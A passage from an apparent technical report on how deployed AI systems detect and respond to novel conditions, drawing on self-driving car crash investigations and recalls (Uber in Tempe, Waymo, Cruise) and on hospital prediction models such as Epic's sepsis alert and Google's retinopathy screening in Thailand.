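The threshold should be set using familiar data alone, as it would have to be in a real system. Guérin and colleagues instead chose the value that best balanced detections and false alarms on the test, and acknowledged that this set aside a hard problem. With a threshold fixed in advance, a test could report false alarms per hour of operation on recordings that include rain, glare and dirty lenses. It could also report the share of alarms that would be genuine at several assumed rates of novelty, so that a reader who thinks novelty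 is ten times rarer than the developer does could use the figure for that rate.

For each group of inputs, the test should also count the right and wrong answers among those the detector accepted and among those it flagged. Dario and colleagues came close to this in their study of runway images, where they reported the errors their monitors caught and the correct answers the monitors rejected. It would help to report separately on the three cases that Hodge and colleagues illustrate with foreign, rare and unlearned traffic signs, because one combined score would hide a weakness in any of them.

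Hodge and colleagues want independent testers to verify a model before deployment. Independent testing would suit the model's novelty detector too. If the testers choose the novel inputs themselves and keep them secret from the developers, the test is closer to the unexpected situations the detector is meant to catch. They could also run the whole system, including its fallback, in simulation or on a closed track, and count collisions and needless stops with the detector on and off.

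## Crash investigations and recalls of self-driving cars

Benchmarks can test a system's alarms, but they cannot show whether an alarm would have prevented an injury. Crash investigators can sometimes tell, because a self-driving car records what its sensors detected, how its software labelled each object, and when the car braked or steered. Each case raises four questions: was the situation outside what the makers had built the system for, did the system detect anything unusual, did it respond well, and did the fallback help?

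Some of the evidence is more independent than the rest. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents, wrote the report on the first case. Much of the later evidence comes from recall reports, which manufacturers write themselves and file with the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Recalling a robotaxi usually means updating its software, which the company can do itself because it owns the cars.

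### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes the system's record of its last seconds:

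| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
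| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the system never labelled her a pedestrian. It predicted an object's movement partly from the object's previous positions, but discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label. After each change, the system treated her as a new object with no history of movement, although she was walking steadily across the road.

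The correct label might not have been enough either. The system assigned no destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict their crossing only if it had tracked them continuously as pedestrians. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

The crash happened within the conditions Uber had set for testing, which allowed night driving on dry, mapped roads at up to 45 miles per hour. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and people commonly wheel bicycles across roads. The pedestrian may still have been novel to the classifier, but nobody outside Uber can check that without the training data, whereas the omission in the design is much better documented.

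The system also had a crude way to register novelty, which was to label an unknown object "other." It first did so 5.2 seconds before impact. But the software treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path, so the label made the car less cautious. The software also didn't respond to the repeated changes of label, which were another warning.

The car could have stopped in time if it had started braking when the system first labelled the woman a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. It was then about 50 metres away, and stopping from 44.6 miles per hour would have taken about 42 metres. That distance assumes the system's maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared, which took 1.4 seconds to reach because the system limited sudden changes in braking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away, and stopping in time would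 have required at least 8.4 metres per second squared, more than the system allowed.

At that point the software detected an emergency but held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme and needless manoeuvres. During the delay, the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert the operator. After the delay, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. The system was then designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually instead of braking as hard as it could. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

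Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. Its automated test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say whether sudden braking caused any of these collisions, but a car that brakes for every false alarm would probably be rear-ended more often.

The main fallback was the operator, who had looked down towards a mobile phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The operator looked down again 6 seconds before impact and back up about 1 second before. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact.

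The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked ideally, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available alongside its own system. It also kept an object's tracking history when the object's label changed, and allowed full braking to soften an unavoidable impact. These three changes would make a car safer around an unknown object even if the car got no better at recognising one.

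### Two cars and one towed pickup

The clearest example of a novel situation occurred in Phoenix on 11 December 2023, when a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards along a center turn lane. The pickup was angled into the next lane, where a Waymo car approaching from behind hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo car hit the pickup several minutes later. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured nobody. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo said its software may have wrongly predicted how a vehicle towed this way would move. Waymo updated the software in all 444 affected cars by 12 January 2024.

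Waymo described such a combination of vehicles as exceptionally rare. Tow trucks and pickups are common on their own, so a detector that scores each object separately would have been unlikely to raise an alarm. A detector based on prediction error, like the one Bogdoll adapted from surveillance video, would have had a better chance of raising one. If the pickup had repeatedly appeared away from its predicted position, the error would have grown, and the car could have slowed down in response. Waymo has not said how long either car followed the pickup, so it is unclear whether there was time for this to work.

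A simpler measure could have prevented the second collision. Warning nearby cars in the fleet after any contact could have kept the second car away from the tow truck, even if no one knew why the first car had hit it. Koopman, Kane and Black's warning that a company may have no time to learn from a near miss applies here, since the collisions were only minutes apart.

### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars for this defect, which it described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) as a tendency to "slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads.

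The developers had foreseen floods, and the software identified this one as a possible danger. A novelty alarm would have added little because the car already had a more specific warning.

The mistake was in how the software responded. Slowing down is a good compromise for many hazards when the software is uncertain, because a slower car does less damage and has more time to react. Deep water is an exception, because a car that enters slowly still ends up in deep water. Stopping on a road where others are driving at 40 miles per hour is also risky, which may explain why the defect was limited to faster roads, although Waymo did not give a reason.

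On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that restricted where and when its cars could drive. It used weather controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a higher risk of floods on faster roads, which narrowed the cars' operational design domain. This restriction depends on knowing where flooding is likely, so a car could still encounter a flood after a cloudburst in an unexpected place. In a letter of 11 May, NHTSA noted that the permanent remedy was still in development and asked Waymo to describe it.

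### Closed freeway lanes

The longest series of failures involved freeway construction. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction area.

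Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars, that its software had failed to recognise construction zones, had wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the software missed the closure, a detector that flagged an unfamiliar arrangement of signs and cones might have helped. A different remedy is needed if the software recognised the closure but entered the lane to avoid something else, because the fault was then in how it weighed the two dangers. Waymo did not say how many of the 13 entries had each cause.

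The closures in Phoenix were also planned, so a car with an accurate list of that night's roadworks would not need to recognise a ramp-closure sign. Waymo's remedy included operational changes to identify planned construction zones better, along with more help from remote assistants if a car entered one.

The June software update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. This fallback for uncertain detections is useful because the defect was that cars drove through the zones at speed. Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June, and Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the cars' return on 29 July. The trade magazine Roads & Bridges, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, counted this recall as the fleet's sixth.

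Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes after the update, between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports from the next recall filing that the company released another update on 6 November so that its cars would encounter such lanes less often. Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones.

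These failures occurred in clusters. Six entries in Phoenix fell on two dates, seven in the Bay Area fell on one, and three fell on 9 November. Cars with similar software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so these 16 of the 24 entries in 2026 amount to about four independent events. This makes it hard to judge the November update. The eight autumn incidents before it averaged one every four or five days, and at that rate 0.65 would be expected in the next three days. The three entries in that period look much worse, but if they count as a single event, the result is consistent with an update that changed little or helped somewhat.

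By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 139 days without an entry, at the same level of freeway driving, to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen to a tenth of its autumn level. Clustering would make the test take longer.

### California's restriction and the November recalls

On 10 November, the day after the three cars entered the closed lanes, police were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 by driving across its lanes, a manoeuvre known as a traffic break. A Waymo car tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before an officer blocked its way.

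Starting 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones with workers present and said the latest had followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The order became public on 17 November, when *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported the department's finding of an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused freeway service across the country. It had offered that service in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

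To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to convince the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Requiring both detection and response matches the two causes that Waymo gave in the spring. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reported that the department had set no timetable and that Waymo was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

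On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, which appear to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. Recall 26E086 concerns cars entering closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that, as of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries.

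The other recall concerns people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to it, in which a car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed a software update to address the problem on 6 November. The description suggests that the car recognised the officer and the signal but did not retain the instruction once the officer was out of sight. Uber's system in Tempe also lost information it had already collected.

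Waymo attributed the closed-lane entries to unusual circumstances. Each arrangement of cones may well have been new to the model, but Waymo's engineers knew about the general problem by November. A hazard can stay novel to a model long after its developers know about it if each fix covers only the arrangements they have already seen. Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise applies here if two closures can differ enough to count as separate kinds.

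A car with a better novelty detector would still need a safe fallback. If it raises an alarm inside a closed freeway lane, it can stop near workers and machinery or cross the cones again into fast traffic. It is safer to act before the car enters the lane, so accurate closure maps and early alarms help. Keeping the fleet off freeways avoids the problem but ends all service there.

### When the fallback does the damage

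A fallback that is safe in most situations can cause injury in others. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

In its recall report, Cruise said the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which the car was programmed to pull over out of traffic. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so they would stay in place after a similar collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

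The car had detected a collision, which was enough to signal that something had gone wrong. Pulling over is a common recommendation in such cases and part of Dietterich's advice for a car that meets an unfamiliar object. But to choose between pulling over and staying put, the software had to recognise what had happened, and it could not recognise a person under the car. If the alarm means that the car's interpretation of the scene is unreliable, the fallback should depend on that interpretation as little as possible. Staying put depends on it less than pulling over does, although it would be the wrong choice on a railway crossing.

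A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 stalled hundreds of Waymo cars. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm this. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

A small excess of requests is enough to cause this. Suppose 50 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 100 a minute. If 120 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 12 minutes. Stationary cars can fill the streets in this way even if every request is sensible and the assistants answer each one correctly.

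Waymo responded by planning to give its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. Knowing about this common cause reduces the number of alarms. It also removes some human checks, so the change is safe only if the cars usually handle these junctions correctly without them.

### Familiar school buses

Self-driving cars can make serious errors even in situations that are not novel, such as encountering a school bus. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that its cars sometimes stopped, or began to stop, for a bus and then drove on while the signals were still active. One such case prompted a federal inquiry. CarScoops reported that the car stopped for a bus with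 its lights flashing and its stop arm and crossing arm extended, then drove on.

The Austin school district counted 20 illegal passes in the school year that began in 2025, and Atlanta's schools knew of at least six, according to The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Waymo about 19 of the Austin incidents and asked whether the company had stopped operating at the times the district requested.

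A school bus is large, brightly coloured and common, and these cars at first responded correctly, so a novelty detector would have had nothing to flag. A failure detector might have caught the mistake. The simple "checker" that Koopman describes might also have caught it, with a rule that the car must not move while the stop arm is out. That rule would still depend on perception to tell whether the arm was out.

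Waymo updated all the affected cars by 17 November 2025. A year later, *Claims Journal* reported that NHTSA had opened a query covering nearly 3,000 cars to find out whether the remedy had failed, because most of the violations had happened after it. Repeated failure after a fix is poor evidence that a situation is novel, because it happened both with freeway closures, where the arrangement of cones varies, and with buses, which all signal in much the same way.

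### What the records leave out

| Case | What the system had registered | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | An unknown object with changing labels | It treated the object as stationary, then delayed braking |
| Towed pickup | Nothing unusual, as far as Waymo has reported | It wrongly predicted the pickup's motion |
| Flood | Water that might be too deep | It slowed down but did not stop |
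| Freeway closures | In some cases, perhaps nothing | It missed the closure or gave another hazard priority |
| Cruise | A collision | It misjudged the kind of collision and pulled over |
| Power cut | Dark traffic lights | It waited for overloaded assistants |
| School buses | The bus | It set off too early |

In five of these seven cases, the system had registered something relevant, and the decisive mistake came afterwards. This suggests that failures don't always result from missed detection, but these cases can't be used to estimate how often they do. They are a small selection of dramatic or repeated failures, and a car that detects a novel object and slows down safely rarely leads to an investigation.

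The recall reports also cannot be used to calculate a detection rate, because they leave out the cases in which cars stopped safely. One car drove into a flood on 20 April, but the reports do not give the number of other floods the fleet met. The fleet's record would be good, with one serious exception, if it had stopped safely for 999 others, but alarming if it had met only one other. The reports do not count false alarms either.

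People outside the companies can't inspect the training data, so they usually infer that an input was novel from how strange it looks to them. A pickup towed backwards at an angle was probably rare in Waymo's data, but Waymo may have had thousands of pictures of traffic cones in closed lanes. The label "other" in the Tempe crash does not show that the input was novel, because a classifier can also fail on a familiar object.

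Recall reports also contain much less detail than a full investigation. Waymo marked the field for the defect's cause "NR", for "not reported", in its filing about the towed pickup, and left it empty in its flood and construction filings of spring 2026. Descriptions elsewhere in those filings partly explain the defects, but in far less detail than the NTSB's record of changing labels and predicted paths. With only the speed and place of impact, an investigator in Tempe might reasonably have concluded that the sensors missed the woman in the dark.

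The NTSB and NHTSA are both investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and this may produce equally detailed evidence. Waymo could publish the same kind of record for the freeway cases, even though nobody was hurt, and include the times when a car detected a closure and did not enter it.

### Crash rates and repeated failures

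In Waymo's latest comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles, its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer involving any injury. Waymo compiles these figures itself and has an interest in the result, but crashes with injuries are harder to overlook than minor contacts, and American regulators require companies to report them.

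Critics mostly question what conclusions the comparison can support. Koopman's point that the record partly reflects the work of remote assistants applies here, as does Strigini's point about changes in the system and its use. For instance, freeway service was available in only a minority of Waymo's areas, and the figures end before the autumn incidents. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car could beat it and still be worse than a sober, careful driver in some situations.

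None of this cancels out a 95% reduction. The cars avoid many of the ordinary mistakes that cause most serious crashes. In its response to the November recalls, Waymo attributed its safety benefits to fewer crashes from human "impairment, distraction, or error." But a car can be far safer than human drivers on average and still fail in situations that most people handle easily.

An average can hide a high risk in rare situations, as a calculation shows. Suppose 0.03% of driving is unusual, the share that Waymo's researchers assigned to the long tail, and set the average human rate of serious crashes at 1. If the car's rate is 0.02 in ordinary driving and 100 in unusual situations, its overall rate is

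0.9997 × 0.02 + 0.0003 × 100 ≈ 0.05

Suppose a self-driving car is 0.02 times as dangerous as the overall average for human drivers in ordinary situations, and 100 times as dangerous as that average in unusual ones. If unusual situations are rare enough, the car could still be 95% less dangerous overall. These rates are invented, and the true figure for unusual situations could be far lower. Human drivers also do worse than their own average in such situations. Readers cannot tell from the published totals whether a car is like this one or equally safe in all situations.

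Many of the failures do not appear in the crash rate. If each of the 24 entries into closed freeway lanes had independently carried a 1% chance of seriously injuring someone, there would still have been a 79% chance that no one was seriously injured. The absence of serious injuries in 24 entries is therefore compatible with a risk that no regulator would accept near road workers. A fair comparison with people would also need the rate at which human drivers enter closed lanes, which is hard to measure because most drivers would not report it.

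Passengers and other road users may be much safer with Waymo's cars on ordinary streets, but construction crews on freeways face the new danger of several cars making the same mistake on one night. California's decision reflects this difference, because it restricted the cars only on freeways.

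## Novel conditions met by AI in hospitals and public health

A hospital's prediction model can encounter novel inputs in two ways. It may receive data unlike its training data, perhaps because the hospital has merged with another or bought a new scanner. Or something biologically new may have reached the population, such as an undescribed virus, which is unfamiliar to doctors as well as to the model. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals faced both problems at once.

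Hospitals can detect novel conditions by comparing this week's patients with last month's, which gives them an advantage over self-driving cars, which have to assess each scene within a second or so.

### The sepsis alert in Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, has a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of American hospitals have used it. At the University of Michigan, a score of 6 triggered an alert.

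In April 2020 the hospital switched off its sepsis alert. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes the alerts as spurious and attributes them to the pandemic, which had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Bacteria had been a common cause of fever on the wards, but many feverish patients now had a virus, which antibiotics do not treat.

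The link between the inputs and the right answer had changed, so this was more than a covariate shift. A detector that scored patients one at a time might have found little to flag, since one person with a fever and a racing pulse looks much like another. The change could be detected only across many patients.

Karandeep Singh, who heads the hospital's committee on clinical AI, told Piatek in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses had reported alerts "at levels that felt untenable". The committee acted three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

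The alerts may not have been "spurious". *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), a later study that Singh also worked on, counted the alerts but did not measure their accuracy. It notes that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave died or needed intensive care, so the model may have been correctly identifying very sick people. Even so, many hospitals' sepsis routines assume a bacterial infection and may not suit COVID-19. Pausing the alert was sensible either way, but the pause does not show how much the model had deteriorated.

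The model had also performed poorly before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63, well below the figure reported by the developer, Epic. According to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025), the alert caught 33% of sepsis cases in independent validation, and 12% of its alarms were correct. Part of the gap between the hospital's figures and Epic's comes from how each defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objects that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone.

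A novelty detector might have helped explain the surge in April, but it would not have revealed that about seven in eight alerts on ordinary patients were already false.

### Alerts at 24 hospitals

Wong and colleagues counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, with a maximum of one per patient per day. They aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

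| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients and would have raised the share with an alert even if the model and the remaining patients had not changed. But the cancellations could explain only part of the increase. If none of the patients who left had been triggering alerts, the original 953 alerts would have been spread over 6,634 patients, a share of 14%. The actual share was 21%, so hundreds of additional patients were setting off the alert each day. It is impossible to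 tell from the count how many of them had sepsis.

The number of alerts rose too late to help the hospitals discover the new virus. In the week of the first diagnosed case, the count was within its usual range, and a week later it was slightly lower. The surge was obvious only after two or three weeks. Monitoring the count could still have warned the hospitals about a problem with their model.

### Monitoring a model without waiting for outcomes

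Hospitals must wait two weeks to directly check the accuracy of a model that predicts whether patients will die within two weeks. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tried a monitor that does not need these outcomes. They trained such a model on records from seven Toronto hospitals and simulated its use up to August 2020, with data on 143,049 patients in all. Each day, the monitor tested whether the distribution of the model's predictions from the previous 14 days differed from that of earlier predictions.

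The monitor flagged a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. But the team found no shift when it compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data. A change lasting a few weeks can probably disappear in an average over several months, so the length of the window matters as much as the choice of statistical test.

Some routine changes measurably worsened model performance. After one hospital altered how often it ordered two blood tests, D-dimer (used to look for clots) and BNP (used to look for heart failure), the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. By contrast, when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, the monitor detected no shift. Finlayson and colleagues list this switch among their standard examples of changes that can disrupt a model. A checklist of such changes helps staff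 decide where to look, but they still have to measure whether a change has affected their own model.

Updating the model whenever the monitor raised an alarm worked better than leaving it unchanged, but the published AUROC gain of 0.44 during the pandemic is doubtful. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a gain that large means the old model scored at most 0.56, close to guessing. The same model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on most groups of patients.

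The monitor can miss changes and raise false alarms. If a disease changes what a prediction implies about a patient but not how often the model makes that prediction, the distribution of predictions stays the same and the monitor does not detect the change. The team's preferred threshold allows a 1% chance of a false alarm per test, so a daily test would produce three or four false alarms a year for a model whose patients had not changed. A hospital with 50 models would have to investigate about 180 a year.

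### Why one hospital cannot supply a rate

The Michigan case shows that a pandemic can make a deployed alert unusable, but not how often this happens. Estimating a rate would also require knowing how many hospitals ran the same model through the same months without trouble. Hospitals also differ in how likely they were to notice and report a problem. Michigan had a committee that could switch off an alert and researchers who published what happened, but a hospital where tired staff ignored the alerts would have left no such record.

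The sepsis model's performance varies widely between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside evaluations with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Reading only one of these evaluations could therefore have given someone the wrong impression of the model.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Although each system had tuned the new version on its own past patients, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a threshold copied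 from one to the other would have worked quite differently. Between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the old one.

Four health systems provide stronger evidence than one, but all four are large and had staff able to run the study. Among the 24 hospitals in the pandemic count, the share of patients with alerts was generally higher at larger hospitals and varied among smaller ones. An estimate for small hospitals would require data from many more of them.

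### Eye screening in Thailand

Refusing an input instead of answering has drawbacks, and they can be serious. One example is Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and results could take ten weeks. Google's model was meant to give a result in under ten minutes.

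Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics who used the system to screen for diabetic retinopathy. Its designers had trained the model on high-quality photographs and made it reject any picture below a set standard. The clinics were often poorly lit, and nurses often screened dozens of people an hour. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) gives a range of 8% to 39%, which suggests that the rejection rate depended heavily on conditions.

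The rejected pictures were a clear case of covariate shift, because the patients and the disease were ordinary and only the photographs were unusual, being dark or blurred. Patients whose pictures were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid leave. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing pictures, and they were frustrated when the system rejected one in which they could see no sign of disease.

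A national programme with that rule would have overwhelmed the specialists. Thailand aimed to screen 2.7 million people a year, 60% of those with diabetes. If the system had rejected images from a fifth of them, 540,000 people would have needed appointments, in addition to those whose images showed disease. That is about ten extra patients per specialist every working day. Patients who could not travel to an appointment would have received no result.

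Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that Google's team changed the fallback. Eye specialists began reviewing the refused pictures alongside the patient's medical records, and patients travelled only if the specialist thought it necessary. In the terms of Chow's rule, this lowered the penalty for a handover without changing the model, so the system could reasonably refuse more pictures. The specialists' time was still scarce, and some pictures may have been too poor for them to assess.

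*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of 7,651 patients at nine sites. The model caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same images. In all, 31.5% of patients were referred because of disease, poor vision or unreadable images. Judging the burden of abstaining would require a separate figure for referrals due to unreadable images.

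### Searching hospitals for new diseases

The systems in Michigan and Thailand were meant to help with known diseases. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) treats anomaly detection as a general way to find hazards before people are exposed to them, and to trigger a fail-safe when a model receives unfamiliar input. It proposes that detectors continually scan hospitals for novel biological hazards. Such a system would learn the usual pattern of symptoms, test results and diagnoses, then alert people to patients or clusters that did not fit.

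The same alarm could serve both purposes. A cluster of patients whom a pneumonia model cannot place may mean that the model is out of date, or that the patients have something no doctor has seen. What should happen next depends on the cause:

| Cause of the alarm | Who has to act | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner or record software | The hospital's AI committee and technical staff | Check the inputs and retune the model |
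| Unfamiliar mix of patients | The AI committee and the doctors using the model | Rely on clinical judgement until someone has tested the model on them |
| New disease | Doctors, laboratories and health authorities | Take samples, isolate patients if necessary, and report the cluster |

These responses can conflict. Switching off a failing alert spares nurses useless interruptions, but if the score stops too, health officials lose a possible sign of an outbreak. A hospital can avoid this by hiding the alerts while still recording the scores, which is technically easy. When the four health systems moved to Epic's new sepsis model, they left the old one running silently.

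False alarms are harder to avoid because hospital data change for many reasons unrelated to disease. Finlayson and colleagues give examples in the *Supplement* to their article. When American hospitals adopted a new set of diagnostic codes, the apparent frequency of one in six diagnostic categories rose or fell by more than 20%. After a change in how the government classified and paid for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately. A detector monitoring those records would have falsely signaled an epidemic.

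Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". If a system succeeds with probability p, it has k nines, where

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

so 99.99% reliability is four nines. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run one check a day and health officials can investigate one false alarm a month. The hospitals make about 30,000 checks a month, so only one in 30,000 may go wrong, which is about 4.5 nines. Requiring the same signal from two hospitals would make this much easier if their errors were independent. Often they are not, since hundreds of hospitals share a software supplier and a change in billing rules reaches all of them together.

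Hendrycks and Mazeika expect better detectors to reduce alarm fatigue, but a scanning system that produced even one alarm per hospital per week would more likely add to it.

### What surveillance has found

Existing surveillance has a mixed record with new threats. Google Flu Trends, a tool meant to watch for unusual disease, estimated influenza levels in the United States from internet searches. According to the supplement by Finlayson and colleagues, it relied too heavily on seasonal patterns and completely missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which did not follow the usual winter timing. It later overestimated flu by a wide margin. The tool had met conditions outside its training data, and its estimates gave no warning of this.

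Doctors in Wuhan raised the alarm about COVID-19 in late December 2019, when they noticed a cluster of pneumonia cases they could not explain. Laboratories sequenced the genetic material in fluid from patients' lungs, which does not require guessing which organism to look for, and found a new coronavirus. Researchers published its genome on 11 January 2020. Sequencing identified the virus within about two weeks of the doctors' suspicions, but the earliest known patients had fallen ill weeks before that, and someone first had to decide that patients' samples were worth sequencing.

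Wastewater can reveal an infection before anyone sees a doctor. In June 2022, British health officials announced that they had repeatedly found related polioviruses in London sewage since February, although no one had reported a case of paralysis. The monitoring succeeded, though the announcement came months after the first sample. But the laboratories were testing for polio, a known virus, so this success does not show that the same tests would detect a new one.

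Untargeted sequencing of sewage could in principle find an uncatalogued virus. But sewage is full of uncatalogued organisms, as the samples behind *METAGENE-1* showed, so an unknown sequence alone is not enough to raise an alarm. A more useful sign is a sequence that becomes more common week after week in several places, as a spreading infection would. Waiting for that pattern avoids many false alarms but uses up some of the time that early detection was supposed to gain.

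### Monitoring rules after release

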